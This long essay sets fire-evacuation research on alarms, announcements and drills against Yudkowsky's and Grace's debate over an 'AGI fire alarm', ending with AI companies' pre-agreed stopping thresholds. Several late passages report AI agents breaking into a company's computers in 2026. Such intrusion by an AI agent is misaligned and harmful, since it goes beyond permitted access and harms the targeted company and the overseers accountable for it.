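The number of deaths in a fire is a poor measure of how slowly people responded, because the time they have to escape varies so much. A half-minute delay is a third of the time that people near the stage at The Station had, but only about 6% of the time available in a building that stays safe for eight minutes. The average delay in the 13-storey Canadian office drill, 84 seconds, would have left someone near that stage with six seconds to reach the door. People in the American office fire of 2008 took about 20 times as long to start leaving as the crowd at The Station.

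## What makes people leave sooner

Crowds that can see flames may start to leave within half a minute. Most people who hear a fire alarm see nothing unusual, so the building's managers have to give them a reason to leave. Managers can change what the announcements say, what the staff do, how often people practise evacuating, how many false alarms they hear, and whether music and work continue during an alarm.

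### Five evacuations at Monument station

Proulx and Sime (1991), in *To Prevent 'Panic' In An Underground Emergency*, tested announcements for Newcastle's metro authority, which wanted to know whether its communication system would work in an emergency. They first studied how well the stations informed passengers on an ordinary day, especially about finding their way. They then evacuated Monument, the station with the most complicated layout, five times. An alarm bell rang every time, but the other information passengers received varied between evacuations.

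| Evacuation | Staff members | Announcements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | Two | None |
| 3 | None | Minimal, with no instructions |
| 4 | Two | Directive |
| 5 | None | Directive, with improvements |

A directive announcement tells people what has happened and what to do. Proulx and Sime measured how soon people started to move and how long the station took to clear, and judged whether people behaved appropriately. They singled out the two evacuations with directive announcements as rapid and safe.

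The most useful comparison is between the minimal announcements and the improved directive ones, because there were no staff to help in either case. Passengers heard a bell and a loudspeaker both times, so the better result must be due to the content of the announcements or to luck, not to the sound of a voice. The last evacuation also shows that a station can empty quickly without staff on the spot, though staff may matter more when the announcements are poor.

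With only one trial of each kind, luck could plausibly explain the result. Even if the announcements had made no difference, the two directive evacuations would have been the best two in one of every ten such experiments, because there are ten ways to pick two evacuations out of five. The number of passengers does little to rule out luck, because people in the same station copy each other, and a few people who start quickly can get everyone else moving. Only repeating the same condition could show how much the times vary from day to day.

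An engineer also can't use the experiment to work out how many minutes an announcement would save in a hotel or an office. Metro passengers are awake, dressed and already on their way somewhere, while a hotel guest woken at night would have to get out of bed and dress before leaving, however good the message.

Proulx and Sime concluded that the public need prompt instructions that explain what is happening, what to do and why. Their subtitle asks why staff should not tell people the truth. At Monument, people evacuated safely when the announcements were frankest, although the usual reason for withholding the truth was that it would cause panic.

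### What an announcement changes

People who hear a bell have to work out what it means. A spoken message can tell them, "There is a fire in the ticket hall. Leave by the north stairs now." The word "fire" identifies the event, so nobody can mistake the alarm for a telephone. Naming the place makes the message easier to believe, because it suggests that somebody has found the fire, and it lets listeners judge how close they are. Naming an exit gives them less reason to look for one or ask a stranger.

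There is some evidence for each of these effects. Nilsson and Frantzich (2010), in *Design of Voice Alarms*, used a questionnaire at an IKEA store and unannounced evacuations at Lund University in Sweden. People remembered a message more accurately if it mentioned fire, and a synthetic voice worked as well as a human one. These results were preliminary, and people who remember a message may not act on it. On whether people believe there is a fire, Haydock (2000), in *The Interaction Between Occupants and Fire Alarm Systems in Complex Buildings*, cites a fire drill in which Pauls and Jones added a message to the alarm. Of 51 people who changed their minds and decided there was a fire emergency, 32 said it was because of the announcement. An earlier Lund report, *Fire alarm in a public building* (1996), found that a spoken message greatly improved people's understanding of what to do.

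An announcement also reaches everybody at once, and each listener knows that the others have heard it. This is a step towards common knowledge, in which everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Common knowledge matters here because people who are ready to leave often wait for others to go with them. *The Variation of Pre-movement Time in Building Evacuation* (Forssberg, Kjellström and colleagues, 2019) analysed videos of 40 unannounced evacuations. In some cinemas and classrooms, people who had started to get ready sat down again because nobody else was leaving.

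### Spoken messages against bells and sirens

Later tests disagree about whether speech gets people moving sooner. Purser (2010), in *Comparisons of Evacuation Efficiency and Pre-travel Activity Times*, thought people might have become less responsive to voice alarms as they became more common. He monitored evacuations of a shopping centre, a theatre and a large office building, then compared a sounder, a long message and a short message in a university teaching room with hidden cameras. Voice alarms still produced shorter and more reliable response times than sounders, especially among people who were awake but did not know the building. People usually listened to the whole message, and sometimes its first repeat, before they set off. The short message got people moving sooner than the long one but was less reliable.

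Forssberg and colleagues list figures for a British university room with the same three signals, very probably from this experiment. The mean delay was 35.4 seconds with the siren, 22.9 with an informative message and 12.9 with a short one. Responses to the short message varied more, with a standard deviation of 7.3 seconds against 4 for the informative one. But someone one standard deviation slower than average after the short message would still have started before the average person who heard the informative one. Each group had only 15 to 17 people, and people in one room influence each other.

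The cinemas in the Swedish videos gave the opposite result. The table shows the mean times in seconds.

| Alarm | Evacuations | People timed | Recognising the alarm | Getting ready | Total | Slowest person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 14 | 891 | 29.7 | 14.4 | 44.0 | 138 |
| Bell | 10 | 880 | 19.0 | 13.4 | 32.5 | 224 |
| Siren | 6 | 89 | 22.1 | 7.9 | 30.0 | 179 |

People who heard a voice alarm took 11.5 seconds longer to start leaving than people who heard a bell. Nearly all of that difference arose before they recognised the alarm, which fits Purser's observation that people listen to the end of the message.

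The recordings were incomplete in two of the 14 voice evacuations. Forssberg and colleagues think this may have slowed people down, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the voice and the bell. If the audiences were of similar size and the average time in the other 12 had matched the bell's, people in the two faulty evacuations would have had to take almost two minutes on average. The slowest person in any of the 14 took 138 seconds.

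Bayer and Rejnö (1999), in *Utrymningslarm*, tested six combinations of alarms in 18 evacuations of one cinema in Malmö. The mean delays were roughly 25 to 30 seconds with a voice, 15 to 25 with a bell and 15 to 20 with a siren, so differences between cinemas are not a good explanation either.

A simple calculation shows how both results could be right. Leaving aside the time it takes to get ready,

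average delay = time spent listening + share of people who go looking × time they spend looking

Suppose hearing a message takes 11 seconds longer than noticing a bell, and anyone who looks for information spends two minutes on it. The message then saves time on average only if it stops at least 9% of people from looking. In a metro station or a shopping centre, where a bell leaves many people puzzled, a message could easily do that. In a cinema, hardly anyone can carry on as normal once a bell drowns out the film, so there may be little searching to prevent.

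The cinema averages may also make the tones look more effective than they were. Some people stayed in their seats until the alarm stopped, and others covered their ears. Forssberg and colleagues either estimated a time for these people or left them out. If more people ignored bells than ignored voices, leaving them out would bias the comparison in favor of bells.

Voice alarms show no clear advantage over bells in shops. The mean delay in four Swedish department-store evacuations with a voice alarm was 35.9 seconds, compared with 25 to 37 seconds in British Marks & Spencer shops with a bell. The shops differed in too many ways for this to be a test of the alarms, but the British results show that a bell can be enough when other things are in place.

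British engineers nevertheless planned for very large differences in how long people need to recognise an alarm. Haydock reproduces figures for this from a draft design guide, DD 240.

| Building | Live instructions | Recorded message | Bell or siren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices and factories | Under 1 minute | 3 minutes | Over 4 minutes |
| Shops and places of assembly | Under 2 minutes | 3 minutes | Over 6 minutes |
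| Hospitals and nursing homes | Under 3 minutes | 5 minutes | Over 8 minutes |

Live instructions came from somebody who could monitor the building, such as by closed-circuit television. The guide described information about human behaviour as incomplete. Haydock documented two evacuation drills at a shopping centre in Preston, where a recorded message told the public to leave by the nearest exit. In September 1998, 460 people left in 2 minutes 30 seconds, and in February 1999, 420 left in 2 minutes 40 seconds. The guide's figures are far longer than these drills suggest, since everyone had left the building within the time the guide allowed just for recognising the alarm. However, the staff knew about both drills beforehand, and Haydock had no evacuation with a bell for comparison.

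A clear message can also fail to get people moving at once. In the Malaysian hotel drill, staff heard a recording telling them to leave immediately. Noumeur and colleagues sorted what staff did next into 30 sequences of actions. Only two began with following the instructions, while 17 began with investigating.

### Drills and training

Drills should shorten the delay because people practise the decision to leave as well as the route. Someone who has walked out at the same sound several times has less to work out when they hear it again. They have also seen their colleagues leave, so they can expect others to go with them.

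The hotel study provides the best evidence that past drills help. Noumeur and colleagues asked staff how often they had taken part in drills, and compared those who estimated that they took one to three minutes to start leaving with those who estimated a minute or less. Each step up in drill participation multiplied the odds of being in the slower group by 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.69), which would reduce a 50% chance of being in that group to 21%.

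Staff who attended more drills were also less likely to take longer than three minutes, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The times are staff's own estimates, and keen employees may both attend more drills and leave more promptly.

Fire training did not shorten the delay. The estimates point towards longer delays among trained staff, though none is statistically significant. This may be because training often means a talk or a demonstration, while a drill involves leaving the building. But staff who had been trained had often done a drill too, so it is hard to separate the two effects with only 80 people. Noumeur and colleagues suspect that the training was poor, and cite research on the World Trade Center in which 60% of the people studied thought their training had not prepared them to evacuate at all.

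They also report that staff who knew the evacuation procedure started sooner, but this is doubtful. As published, the estimate means that knowing the procedure made people more likely to take one to three minutes to start, rather than a minute or less. Their interpretation would be right only if they had coded the answers in reverse.

In the 2008 American office fire, training appeared to save about 1.4 minutes, but the estimate was too uncertain to show whether training helps.

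Repeating a drill with the same people gives a more direct comparison. *F.A.S.T*, a paper about an evacuation simulation program, describes two successive exercises at a school. In one building, the first pupil came out after 16.2 seconds in the first exercise and 5.2 seconds in the second. The last pupil came out four seconds sooner, after 56.5 seconds instead of 60.5. Practice may have helped the quickest pupils most, or some of them may have been expecting the alarm. If an office held its drill on the same date every year, its times would be hard to interpret for the same reason.

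### Staff who act

Staff can make one decision for everyone, so that people don't each have to decide whether to leave. They can also help people who have heard the alarm but are waiting for somebody else to move.

In two evacuations of a Swedish nightclub, people started leaving sooner on average when staff helped and there was a voice alarm than when staff did nothing and there was a siren. In the first evacuation, the 62 people timed took an average of 46.6 seconds to start leaving, and the slowest took 87. In the second, the 84 people timed took an average of 65.4 seconds, and the slowest took almost seven minutes. According to the curve that Forssberg and colleagues fitted to the second evacuation, about a fifth of those people took longer to start than the slowest person in the first.

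Help from staff thus appears to have mattered most for the stragglers, who are usually in the most danger. But the staff and the alarm both changed between the two evacuations, so either could have caused the improvement. There was also only one evacuation of each kind.

In Preston, 15 staff were on duty for the quicker evacuation and ten for the slower one. The staff said the slower one was harder with fewer of them. The ten-second difference fits their account but is too small to confirm it.

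Staff can help only if they respond themselves, and they too may look for confirmation first. Noumeur and colleagues cite a British study of shops in which 60.8% of staff first waited or sought information when the alarm sounded. The Swedish department stores and restaurants dealt with this by playing staff a coded message before the public alarm. That gives staff time to find out what is happening and take up their positions, but the fire keeps growing meanwhile. The customers' delay in these evacuations looks short partly because timing starts after the staff have been warned.

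### Fewer false alarms

Reducing false alarms should make people more willing to believe the next one, but it is easy to overestimate how much. If a building has 500 false alarms for every real fire, better detectors that halve that number still leave 250. The odds that an alarm is real have doubled, but a person who hears one can still be almost certain that there is no fire.

A live announcement from somebody who has seen the fire would change those odds far more. A recorded message triggered by the same detector would not, because burnt toast would set it off as often as it sets off the bell. This may be why Purser worried that people were losing interest in voice alarms.

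Nobody has reliably measured how much sooner people would leave a building if it had fewer false alarms. The best evidence still comes from tornadoes, which kill more people in places with more false warnings. Haydock predicted that repeated false alarms would lengthen delays over the years. Reducing false alarms is still worthwhile, since each one also wastes people's time.

### Stopping the music and the work

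An alarm can switch off a sound system, stop a film or bring up the lights without a manager having to decide. People can then hear the alarm and each other. The activity that was keeping them there has also stopped, so nobody has to feel foolish for walking out.

The videos show that activities hold people back. Some students kept working after the bell began, and office workers took longer than anyone else to recognise the alarm, perhaps because they wanted to finish a task. Forssberg and colleagues also noticed that restaurant customers seemed unwilling to leave food and drink they had paid for. This is better evidence of such reluctance than the stories about Woolworths, but none of the diners refused to leave. After recognising the alarm, the 27 diners took an average of 25 seconds to head for an exit, and all of them had started within 86 seconds.

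Closing the bar or stopping the band might remove some of that delay. At The Station, most of the crowd started to leave at about the moment the band stopped playing, but by then they could also see the fire spreading, so we can't tell how much the silence contributed. To find out, researchers would have to evacuate the same club several times with the same alarm and leave the music on in half of the trials. Until somebody does, the case for stopping the music rests on common sense, but it is fairly strong because stopping the music has almost no downside.

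### An arrangement made in advance

A plain bell works very well in some places. In the Irish primary schools, whole classes started to leave within 8 to 33 seconds. In six evacuations of Swedish university classrooms that also used a bell, students took an average of 75 seconds, and some clearly ignored it. One student looked in the corridor, saw no sign of a fire, came back and sat down.

The researchers had arranged for the teacher to leave before the alarm so as not to influence the students, which probably explains part of the difference. The students were also adults who could decide for themselves whether to leave, and in some of the rooms the bell rang only in the corridor, so students there may have thought it did not concern them. The primary-school children knew the sound and did not have to interpret it, because the school had already decided that it meant everyone should leave,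 and a teacher made sure that they did.

The alarm is a small part of the arrangements for getting people out. Somebody has to choose a signal and teach people to recognise it. They also have to decide beforehand what people should do when they hear it, because during a fire there may be no time to discuss whether to evacuate one floor or the whole building. *Strategies for Ensuring Appropriate Occupant Response to Fire Alarm Signals* (Proulx, 2000) ties a good response to a fire safety plan as well as to training and education.

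People also need a route that they will use. None of the shoppers in Preston left through the emergency exits at the back of the shops, and Haydock had seen customers in other evacuations object when security guards sent them to an unfamiliar exit. Signs alone had not persuaded them. The guards had to insist, and they could because the centre's management had already given them the job of clearing the building.

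## What the fire evidence says about an alarm for AI

Children in a well-drilled school leave when the bell rings because adults decided beforehand what the bell means. Eliezer Yudkowsky explains the effect of fire alarms differently in his 2017 essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and he bases an argument about AI on that explanation.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky was answering people who thought AGI was so far off that work on its dangers could wait. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

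1. People who see an ambiguous sign of danger hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish.
2. A fire alarm removes that fear by creating common knowledge that it is acceptable to leave.
3. AGI will have no such alarm.
4. So nobody should wait for one before acting.

As evidence that people fear looking foolish, he cites the 1968 experiment in which students mostly sat through smoke when in groups but reported it when alone. Smoke under a door is stronger evidence of fire than an alarm, yet people hesitate over the smoke and, he says, have no trouble responding to the alarm. If they hesitated because they doubted there was a fire, they would hesitate more over the alarm. He concludes that they are worried about what others will think, and mistake that worry for uncertainty about the fire.

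He defends the third premise with two historical examples. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Successes in AI are also ambiguous. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could conclude that AI had advanced or that chess needed less intelligence than they had thought.

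Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel where most of the AI researchers agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He took this to mean that their confidence about the distant future did not come from any worked-out model of progress.

He asks people who say they are too uncertain to act to imagine a world where everyone gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by a certain year and agrees on the right response. Someone who would find it much easier to act in that world is probably not held back by doubts about the date.

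### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who has surveyed machine-learning researchers about AI, replied in 2021, tentatively accepting that people hide their fear but doubting that fire alarms stop them from doing so. In the filmed experiment with an alarm and smoke, participants stayed put when the actors beside them did. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited to be told what to do, then responded quickly when a person in a vest told them to go.

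Grace then asks what an alarm could make common knowledge. It can hardly be that there is a fire, since there usually isn't one. It might be that there is a small probability of fire, but people have no idea what probability an alarm implies. It might be that people should now leave, but Grace would expect to look silly to her housemates if she went outside and called the fire brigade over an alarm without smoke. Since people sometimes ignore alarms, no one in the room can be sure how the others regard this one.

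She suggests several other ways that alarms might get people out. The table sets them against the research on fires and drills.

| Mechanism | How it would work | Evidence from fires and drills |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The alarm gives people a reason to act that does not rest on their own judgement | Most hotel staff in the Malaysian drill investigated, waited or carried on working first |
| Authority | Staying means trouble with whoever runs the building | Delay was less common in videos where staff guided people |
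| Norms | Leaving is what a cooperative person does | Groups in the World Trade Center settled on new norms by talking |
| Prior commitment | People decided earlier to leave if the alarm rang | Hotel staff who had joined more drills tended to start sooner |
| Noise | Staying is unpleasant | Some Swedish cinemagoers covered their ears and stayed |
| Waking or alerting | The alarm reaches people who have noticed nothing | Canadian residents with poor alarms took three times as long to start leaving |

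The evidence is strongest for alerting and authority. The drills are weaker evidence for prior commitment, because people who practise also learn the route and see their colleagues leave.

Grace thinks concern about a danger usually grows in steps. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, a second sniffs and wonders if it is smoke, and a third goes to look. She sees the same pattern in larger dangers. Smaller groups were already worried about ozone depletion and investigating it before 1976, when the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that certain chemicals were causing it. Several countries then banned those chemicals. Concern about experiments with recombinant DNA also began with a few scientists and led to a conference on the risks, although others opposed those scientists throughout.

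This is a good description of milling, which fire researchers have observed many times. But milling takes time, and people in a group can persuade each other to stay. Grace admits that the process is not obviously adequate for AI.

Her last point is that people build fire alarms. Somebody chose how much smoke should set off the detector and taught everyone to go outside when it sounds. If AI has no similar alarm, one reason is that nobody has built one. She recommends choosing measurable benchmarks in advance and getting recognised authorities to agree on what precautions to take when AI reaches them.

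### Better evidence than Grace had

Grace's evidence that people ignore alarms consisted of two films, a selection of social-media posts and the Woolworths fire. The psychologist who appears in the smoke film told her that the participants were real but his team had not written up the experiment. The posts all described ignored alarms, and people who leave when an alarm sounds and return ten minutes later have little to post about.

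The Woolworths fire adds little evidence, because Grace was unsure how reliable the story about the diners was, and witnesses in Manchester give it almost no support.

Kinateder and Warren's laboratory experiment is much better evidence that people ignore alarms, since 22 of 25 people in the real room stayed when their companion did. Researchers have also measured delays of many minutes in apartment buildings and offices. But in most school, shop and cinema drills, people start to leave within a minute, so Grace's examples make ignoring alarms look more typical than it is.

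### Is it fear of looking foolish?

Yudkowsky's comparison between smoke and alarms depends on people responding readily to alarms, and often they don't. People also seem to move sooner when the evidence of danger is stronger, which would be surprising if doubt about the danger hardly mattered. At The Station, most of the crowd reacted to the flames before the alarm sounded. Hardly any North Tower survivors gave an alarm as their main reason for leaving, while many said it was the building moving.

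The Station fire does not clearly contradict him, though. The fire was above the stage, and everyone in the audience could see that everyone else was looking at it, so the flames were both strong evidence and close to common knowledge.

People also delay when nobody is watching. Residents of the Canadian apartment buildings took longer to start leaving than office workers did, for reasons unrelated to embarrassment, such as getting dressed. In Kinateder and Warren's real laboratory room, eight of the 25 people tested alone stayed, although they may have worried about what the experimenters would think.

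Another problem is that people may assume somebody else will act. In an earlier experiment by Latané and Darley, which Grace discusses, participants heard someone in another room apparently having a seizure. Those who believed they were the only listener were much more likely to help, and on average reacted in less than a third of the time taken by those who thought other people could hear it too. Fear of looking foolish is an unlikely explanation for the difference, because the other supposed listeners could not see what the participant did.

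Grace came to doubt that fear is the main source of the embarrassment, because she finds it equally hard to wear a cape in public or be the first to dance. Walking out of a room may look like an attempt to lead the group, and people may dread finding that nobody follows. Her example suggests a test in which someone says, "I'm just going outside because I'm unreasonably cautious." Saying this should make leaving harder if people mainly fear looking scared, but easier if they mainly fear seeming to claim authority over the group. Grace's intuition is that it would make leaving easier.

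So embarrassment probably does hold people back, but it is one of several causes of delay. It has also affected discussion of AI in at least one case. A journalist writing in DT Next's *Loss of control* (2026) had put off an article on AI as a threat to human survival, partly because it seemed premature at best and scaremongering at worst, and partly because other issues seemed more pressing. The journalist wrote one after AI agents broke into a company's systems that summer.

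### Do alarms work through common knowledge?

Yudkowsky's idea is coherent, as a small extension of the earlier calculation about false alarms shows. In that calculation, leaving took 20 minutes and saved an average of 100,000 minutes of life if there was a dangerous fire. Suppose that looking foolish is as bad as losing 200 minutes. A person who wants to lose as little as possible on average leaves when

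chance of a dangerous fire × 100,000 > 20 + chance of looking foolish × 200

The chances in the table are illustrative.

| Sign | Chance of a dangerous fire | Gain from leaving | Chance of looking foolish | Cost of leaving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke under a door | 1 in 1,000 | 100 minutes | 90% | 200 minutes | Stay |
| Fire alarm | 1 in 2,000 | 50 minutes | 5% | 30 minutes | Leave |
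| Smoke that somebody else has remarked on | 1 in 1,000 | 100 minutes | 35% | 90 minutes | Leave |

The alarm is weaker evidence of fire than the smoke, but the person leaves when it sounds because leaving is then unlikely to look foolish. The last row supports Grace. One remark from one other person is far from common knowledge, but it reduces the likely embarrassment enough to change the decision. With these numbers, anyone who sees the smoke leaves once the chance of looking foolish drops below 40%, so small changes in what seems acceptable can matter even if no single event frees everybody at once.

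The same calculation weakens one of Grace's objections. She argues that if people sometimes ignore alarms, an alarm can hardly create common knowledge, because everyone has reason to doubt what the others think. That is true of common knowledge in the strict sense, but a person deciding whether to leave only needs to be fairly confident that the others won't laugh.

Real alarms often fail to make people confident that they may leave. Few people in Proulx and Laroche's survey recognised the standard evacuation signal, so most would not have known that it gave anyone permission to go. In Kinateder and Warren's experiment, the participant and the companion were in the same room as the siren, so it was common knowledge that an alarm was ringing, but the companion's behaviour suggested that this was no reason to leave.

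An experiment could test Yudkowsky's explanation. Researchers could give everyone in a room the same warning, over a loudspeaker in some trials and through private earpieces in others. People would know that the others had heard the warning only when it came over the loudspeaker. If they left sooner in those trials, common knowledge would be the likely reason. The drills used signals that everybody nearby could hear, so they cannot separate the effect of common knowledge from the effect of learning about the fire. Until someone runs this test, common knowledge remains a plausible part of how alarms work, but it has much less evidence behind it than the simpler explanation that alarms inform people who did not know about the fire.

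### Alarms that help without emptying the building

Fire alarms help even though they rarely make everyone leave at once. In the Canadian apartment drills, even residents with good alarms took minutes to start leaving, but they still started far sooner than those with poor ones. Delayed evacuation also contributed to the deaths at Wang Fuk Court, where the alarms were silent.

An alarm can also help by prompting people to look for more information. Suppose someone hears the bell, opens the door, sees smoke and leaves two minutes later. By Yudkowsky's standard they ignored the alarm at first, but without it they might have stayed asleep. Similarly, an AI warning that led governments to investigate and prepare over the following year would be useful even if nobody changed course in the first week.

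A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where Grace also published her essay, argued that she had missed the main problem. The commenter agreed that most dangers come without an alarm, but thought this was very bad. Somebody has to pay for a way of creating common knowledge, so most dangers have none. The commenter saw very little evidence that people are good at coordinating ahead of a danger without an alarm, and cited Covid-19, the Challenger space shuttle disaster, Chernobyl and climate change as failures.

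The evidence from fires supports the commenter's view that a missing alarm does harm. The four examples are less convincing as evidence that common knowledge of the danger was what was missing. By the spring of 2020, almost everyone knew about Covid and knew that everyone else did, but people still disagreed about what to do. Grace herself describes concern about Covid as rising and falling in waves, with enormous differences between individuals. More common knowledge would not have settled those disagreements.

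### Will there be a sign that everyone accepts?

"AGI will have no such alarm" can mean that no event will convince everybody, or that nobody will set up a signal that people have agreed to act on. Yudkowsky believes both, but the evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

Even real flames do not convince everybody, as many people's reactions at The Station showed. AI milestones are much easier to explain away. According to the explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, people once proposed that AGI would be imminent when AI could play Go, pass a Turing test, create art or drive a car. AI has since done these things, and few people took them as a sign that AGI was imminent, although some thought the release of ChatGPT came close to being one.

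People could also disagree about what the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 meant. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, called the reaction panicked and blamed the way OpenAI had restricted its agents. He accused commentators of accepting the industry's account of how powerful its products were.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, now make a more cautious claim. In *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the book's online supplement, they allow that some event might shock the world into action. But they think it more likely that such an event will never come, will come too late, or will be met with a confused response.

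The effect in the title is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that one of the company's AI systems was sentient. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the most easily alarmed person always gives the first warning, and gives it too early. Others rightly dismiss it, but keep dismissing it after the technology has improved.

This is a version of the cry-wolf effect. Research on tornadoes and fire alarms suggests that false warnings do some damage, but not that people stop listening altogether, and no study measures the effect for AI. Warnings about AI have also won support over time. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) lists admirers of the book as different as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. Meta's chief AI officer has said publicly that superintelligence is arriving, according to *Urgent Calls to Halt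 AI Race Grow* (Common Dreams, 2026). People can evidently raise the subject again after others have laughed at it, though neither fact shows that the danger is real.

Building managers can limit the damage from a false alarm by explaining afterwards what set it off. Researchers could similarly explain why a particular AI system is harmless and what result would change their minds.

*Let's build a fire alarm for AGI*, a proposal on LessWrong, accepts Yudkowsky's account of alarms and calls for one that detects when AGI is near, attracts a lot of publicity, and is as simple as a single number. The proposal is modeled on the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses to show how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe.

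Judged by the fire research, this design lacks the most important part of an alarm, which is a plan for responding to it. The clock is famous, but nobody has to do anything when its hands move. As with a fire bell in a building without a plan, people have to work out what the signal means for them. A good AI alarm might not need much publicity. Swedish department stores sent staff a coded message before sounding the public alarm, because the staff had to act first. An AI signal could similarly go to the few regulators and company officials who had already agreed what they would do.

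Yudkowsky predicted that if someone proposed an alarm for AGI, the next person would propose something completely different. Such disagreement would make an alarm harder to build, but not impossible, because officials can choose a standard even if nobody has discovered the right one. Canadian officials did this for fire alarms when they chose 75 decibels for bedrooms and wrote it into the code.

### What survives if alarms do not work as he thought

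Suppose that fire alarms owe little of their effect to common knowledge. Some of Yudkowsky's conclusions would survive.

| Conclusion about AI | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Nobody should wait for a sign that everyone accepts | Yes, because preparation takes time whatever the alarm does |
| Fear of looking foolish makes people too relaxed about AI | Partly, because the smoke experiment supports it without any help from alarms |
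| People would act readily if AI had an alarm | No, because people often hesitate after fire alarms |
| Without an alarm, people will stay as undecided as they are now | No, because staff, rules, conversation and people who go first can also change minds |

The advice not to wait never depended much on fire alarms. Yudkowsky also supports it with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in 30 years, people would start thinking about it immediately.

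The sum that engineers use for evacuations supports the same point. Suppose an undeniable sign came five years before AGI became dangerous. If governments then needed three years to agree on a response and four to develop the means to carry it out, they would be two years late. If they had developed those means beforehand, they would have two years to spare. The long delays after fire alarms strengthen this argument because they suggest that governments would still take time to agree after a clear warning.

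But preparing early is different from leaving early. Grace warns that the absence of an alarm is not in itself a reason to act immediately. Someone who thought the evidence about AI was weak should look at it again and consider how other people's calm may have influenced them, but may still find it weak. Yudkowsky's advice is also fairly modest. He suggests that people who plan to work on AI safety later spend a couple of hours every six months on the best plan they can think of, and publish it even if it isn't good enough.

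### A pessimistic reading and a hopeful one

On a pessimistic reading, the fire research shows that people hesitate even under favourable conditions. They know what fire is, the signal is loud, the exit is marked, and leaving takes a few minutes. With AI, people would have none of these advantages, so the delay should be longer.

Yudkowsky adds that institutions that are failing badly now will not suddenly become competent after a warning. The evidence from fires only partly supports this. Few people in the Cook County building had learned the official plan from drills. But survivors of the World Trade Center attack in 2001 started leaving much sooner than people had in 1993. The signs of danger were also much clearer in 2001, so preparation may explain only part of the improvement.

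The time people take to leave after a fire alarm varies widely, which is a reason for hope about an AI alarm. Irish schoolchildren left within seconds, while residents with poor alarms took about ten minutes. People are much the same in both places, so most of the difference must come from what they were doing, what they heard and what others had arranged. People can change these conditions for AI too. Fire research also gives officials less reason to withhold a warning for fear of panic.

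Grace points out that people who write a rule in advance do not have to look frightened when it applies. A dean who orders students to leave whenever the alarm rings is not embarrassed when it rings at night. A company or government could likewise decide now which test results would stop a project, while nobody has to accuse a colleague of recklessness or admit to being afraid.

She also suggests putting people in smaller rooms. If 500 people hear an alarm in one hall and have a 20% chance of deciding to leave together, there is an 80% chance that nobody leaves. If they are in 100 separate rooms of five, each with the same 20% chance, about 20 rooms will empty, and people in the others may see them go. The chance that nobody leaves is then practically zero. By this reasoning, a few countries or companies that judged the danger for themselves could make it easier for others to follow.

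### Where the comparison breaks down

Both readings assume that AI is enough like a fire for the comparison to hold. One difference is that people who hear a fire alarm know roughly how to leave, even if they doubt that there is a fire. People who worry about AI disagree about whether the equivalent of leaving is more safety research, regulation, a pause or a treaty. Grace gives the example of Hiroshima, which made the whole world take nuclear weapons seriously on the same day but did not make clear what "evacuating" would mean. The wrong response can also do harm. In the Cook County fire, the order to leave sent some people down a staircase that filled with smoke.

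Acting on an AI warning would also demand far more than standing outside for 20 minutes. A fire alarm can be wrong hundreds of times and still be worth obeying because obeying it takes little time or effort. The harm from AI might be far greater than the harm from a fire too, so whether to act depends on numbers that people dispute. The median researcher in a survey that Grace helped run put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at about 5%. Suppose a pause did 1% as much harm as that outcome. If it removed half of the risk, it would prevent 2.5% of the outcome's harm on average and be worthwhile. If it removed only a tenth, it would prevent 0.5% and not be worthwhile. People who leave a burning building early enough don't usually have to estimate how much of the danger they avoid by leaving.

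Competition is a more serious difficulty, because an AI company that stops may lose customers, staff and investors to its rivals. A person who leaves a burning office loses nothing to colleagues who stay. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026) estimates that removing any one company would slow AI by less than 10%. Progress might even speed up, because the company's researchers would probably join a competitor.

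Common knowledge helps much less in this situation, as the next table shows. Its numbers are illustrative scores for one person or company, and higher is better.

| Choice | If the other leaves or pauses | If the other stays or continues |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the building | 3 | 1 |
| Stay in the building | 0 | 2 |
| Pause AI work | 3 | 0 |
| Continue AI work | 4 | 1 |

In the building, each person does best by doing what the other does, so an alarm solves the problem if it makes both people sure that they will both leave. In the AI race, a company scores higher by continuing, whatever the other company does. Both companies can therefore continue even when each knows that the danger is real and that the other knows it too. They then score 1 each, when they would have scored 3 each if both had stopped.

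An agreement with penalties could change this. If a company received a fine worth 2 for continuing while the other paused, its score for doing so would fall from 4 to 2, and a company that trusted its rival to pause would pause too. The score would also fall if the people running the companies believed that whoever won the race would probably die along with everyone else. So how much an alarm could help depends partly on whether they believe this. Astral Codex Ten recommends that each company promise to slow down if all its competitors do, and that it work on technology to check that they have. Those steps would bring the companies closer to the position of the two people in the building.

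Finally, nobody knows how much time there is to respond. Fire engineers can burn furniture in a laboratory and estimate when a corridor will become deadly, but nobody can run a similar test for AGI. If dangerous AGI is 30 years away, the gradual growth of concern that Grace describes may be fast enough, as it was for the ozone layer. If it is two years away, even a well-designed alarm might leave too little time to agree on penalties or set up ways to enforce them.

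## What happened when AI warning signs had a planned response

Grace recommended agreeing on precautions before AI reaches a chosen benchmark. Some AI companies had already done a version of this by writing down which test results would make them stop work on a model. In August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got such a result from a new model, GPT-6 Astra. It was still dealing with an incident from July, when its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into another company's computers. That was a different kind of warning, and OpenAI had no equally specific response ready for it.

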